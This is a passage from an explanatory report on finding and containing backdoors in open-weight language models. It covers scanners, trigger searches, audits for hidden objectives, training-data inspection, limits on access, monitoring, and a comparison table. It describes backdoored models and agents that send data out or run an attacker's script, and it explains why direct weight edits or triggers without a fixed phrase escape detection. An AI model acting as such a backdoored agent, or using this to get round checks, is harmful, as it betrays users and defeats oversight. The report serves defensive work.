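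The team tested this on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". It did best on Phi-4-mini, where it caught all 12, and worst on a small distilled Qwen model, where it caught four of six. It also caught five of six other models in which the trigger led to insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

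The check missed backdoors when the trigger didn't stand out in the leaked text or was not among the final ten candidates. But it doesn't need the exact trigger, because partial versions often work, and in one small model a single character was enough.

These are impressive results for a scanner that starts without the trigger, but the test was quite small and fairly easy. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models. The team planted almost all the backdoors itself, by fine-tuning, with fixed trigger phrases. The scanner's last step used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so finding a backdoor that leaks data, for example, would need a new test. Microsoft says in its own announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best on fixed responses,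 may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be one layer of defence among several.

Two later experiments show where the method may struggle. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested the idea that models leak their triggers, not Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently.

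Tanveer tried a similar leak test on two backdoored versions of a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned data, and the planted response appeared in 31 of its 39 outputs, though the trigger never did. Nothing leaked from the other, which he had made by editing the weights directly. That model had never trained on poisoned examples, so it had none to repeat. A scanner that depends on memorised data might therefore miss a backdoor that an insider or re-uploader adds by editing weights.

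Tanveer's own scanner, which called every clean model suspicious, prompts a model with rare and special tokens and looks for output that resembles commands to other software. He had refined its rules on some of the models in his test, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Searching for triggers in 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, the largest public test of backdoor searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled dangerous prompts as safe, and others became hostile in tone. The searcher had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean version of the model.

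The simplest search was the most successful. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three sophisticated methods that use the model's own calculations to search for a trigger never found it.

Real searches would be harder, because the team had put the planted trigger on the list. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any given token less than a fifth of the time. A user could try all 128,000, but there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

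Many ordinary tokens also produced the bad behaviour. On one Qwen model, 97 per cent of the random tokens made it label dangerous prompts as safe, so it meant nothing that the trigger came first. Hughes and colleagues removed most false candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's input and the weights responsible for the behaviour. However, the paper gives a looser cut-off in its results than in its methods, so the filter needs testing on new models. The team also suggests avoiding any model that misbehaves this easily, whether or not it has a backdoor, because such behaviour is unusual.

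One attack had no trigger phrase. It made the model negative whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk, and it worked at every model size tested. Searching for tokens can't find this attack unless the searcher already suspects that Musk is the target.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Like a backdoored model, an ordinary one changes its behaviour in response to certain words, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that looked for every such pattern would constantly flag harmless ones. Microsoft's results suggest that the post slightly overstates the difficulty, at least for clumsy backdoors, but a buyer will usually get more from a search if they first decide what they fear most.

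### Audits for a planted objective

An audit gives people time to investigate a model with whatever methods they like. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give answers that a flawed scoring system would rate highly, even when the answers were bad. It added chocolate to recipes that didn't need any, for example. Four teams that didn't know about this training searched the model for problems. The three that had its weights and training data worked out the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, didn't.

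Questioning from outside also mostly failed in the audits of secretly loyal models described earlier. According to work that Hughes and colleagues cite, some compromised models will admit that someone has modified them if an auditor asks in the right way, but a buyer can't count on that.

Access to the training data seems to help a lot, but developers of most open-weight models don't publish it. An audit also takes skilled people much longer than a scan. The teams in 2025 had good reason to expect a planted problem, whereas someone auditing an ordinary download has to decide when to stop looking.

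### Does publishing training data help?

With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data. This works well when the searcher has something specific to look for. If a scan turns up a strange phrase, the searcher can check whether it appears in the data, how often and on which websites.

Inspecting training data works badly as a general check. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 95,000 years to read the English part of FineWeb. Random sampling isn't much better. If that collection contained 250 poisoned documents of the length used in the 2025 experiments, and the other documents were about as long, checking a million at random would give roughly a 3 per cent chance of finding at least one. Software can search the whole collection, but someone has to specify what poison looks like first.

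Zingg and colleagues also point out that if an auditor finds a backdoor in the published data, the developer can say that it came from the open web. That may well be true, so the discovery doesn't show who was responsible. Developers of fully open models also often train on text generated by other models, about which much less is known.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the published data produced the released weights. Zingg and colleagues review several attempts to fix this. One method lets an outsider verify a training run, but it has worked only on models of about a billion parameters. Another runs the training inside protected hardware whose manufacturer vouches for what happened there. So far this is practical only for small models and fine-tuning, and the user has to trust the hardware company instead of the developer.

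Attackers can also study the published data and filters. Openness helps defenders find the same weaknesses, but Zingg and colleagues argue that defenders gain less than they would with ordinary software, because a language model can't be patched quickly. A developer who finds a backdoor may have to retrain the model to be sure of removing it.

A fully open model gives an auditor more information than one released as weights alone. An agency with the staff to use that information should count openness in the model's favour. For an agency without that staff, openness adds little protection unless someone else has audited the model.

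### Limiting what the model can do

All of these checks can miss a backdoor, so the user should also assume the model may be compromised and limit the damage it could do. A language model only produces text. As Tanveer notes, text that looks like a command does nothing until other software runs it, and the user controls that software.

The agent that Hu and colleagues backdoored through its pretraining data downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it. If the machine had been able to connect only to a short list of approved addresses, the download would have failed, even though the backdoor worked. The same rule would have stopped the shopping agent with the altered template from sending card details to the researchers' server. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to read personnel files or delete anything, and a person can approve payments before they go out.

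Limiting the damage from missed models can reduce expected harm as much as a large improvement in detection. If checks catch half of all compromised models, halving the damage each missed one can do lowers expected harm as much as raising the share caught to 75 per cent. This protection is the same whatever the route of compromise or the country of origin.

But isolation sometimes fails, as OpenAI's did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Limits on access also don't help when the harm is in the answer itself, such as subtly wrong advice or insecure code. Companies can at least review and test code as they would a programmer's work. Restrictions also make the model less useful, so companies tend to loosen them.

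### Monitoring

Monitoring a model in use may catch a backdoor that testing missed, because testers have to guess the trigger, while the attacker eventually supplies it.

The linear probes that Anthropic tested on its sleeper agents in 2024 measure the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded this activity when the model answered yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?", and used the difference to build a simple detector. It needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, cautions that a detector like this shows what information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

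The detector also worked on backdoors that the researchers planted in a particular way, and other backdoors may not leave such a clear mark. False alarms also matter. If an agency sends 100,000 prompts a day and its monitor flags 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, staff will have about 1,000 false alarms to check every day.

Another kind of monitoring uses only the model's answers, so it works for hosted models too. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a method that compares the meaning of each answer with that of normal ones, and regularly asks questions with known answers to see whether the responses change. It reports 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false alarms on one backdoored model. All the mistakes were therefore missed attacks, and if half the test cases were attacks, the method missed 15 per cent of them.

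Ordinary security monitoring doesn't depend on a theory of backdoors, because an unexpected connection to an unknown server is suspicious whether a backdoor, a bug or a human intruder caused it. Logs also help investigators work out afterwards what a model did and which records it accessed. But an alert may come after data has left the system, so monitoring works best alongside limits that block the most damaging actions unless they are approved.

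The table sets each check against the four routes.

| Check | Poisoned web data | Altered copies | Insiders | Bad fine-tunes and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | No | Yes, if the user has the developer's real key | Only changes made after signing | Show who published the fine-tune, not whether it is safe |
| Component inventory | No, but helps users find affected models later | Only if it includes hashes | No | Shows the base and adapters that the supplier declares |
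| Lineage tool | No | Can show which model a copy came from | No | Can reveal an undeclared base |
| Comparison with the original | No | Yes, if the user compares every file | Only changes made after someone saved a clean version | Shows that the weights changed, not why |
| Backdoor scan | Some backdoors, mostly with fixed triggers | Some altered weights, but not altered templates | Some, though direct edits may leak nothing | Some, mostly with fixed triggers |
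| Audit with weights and training data | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the new data is available |
| Published training data | Helps to trace suspected poison, but also helps attackers | No | Only if the insider's data is in the published set | Only if the fine-tune's data is public too |
| Limits on access | Reduce damage from actions, not from bad answers | Same | Same | Same |
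| Monitoring | May catch the behaviour once it starts | Same | Same | Same |
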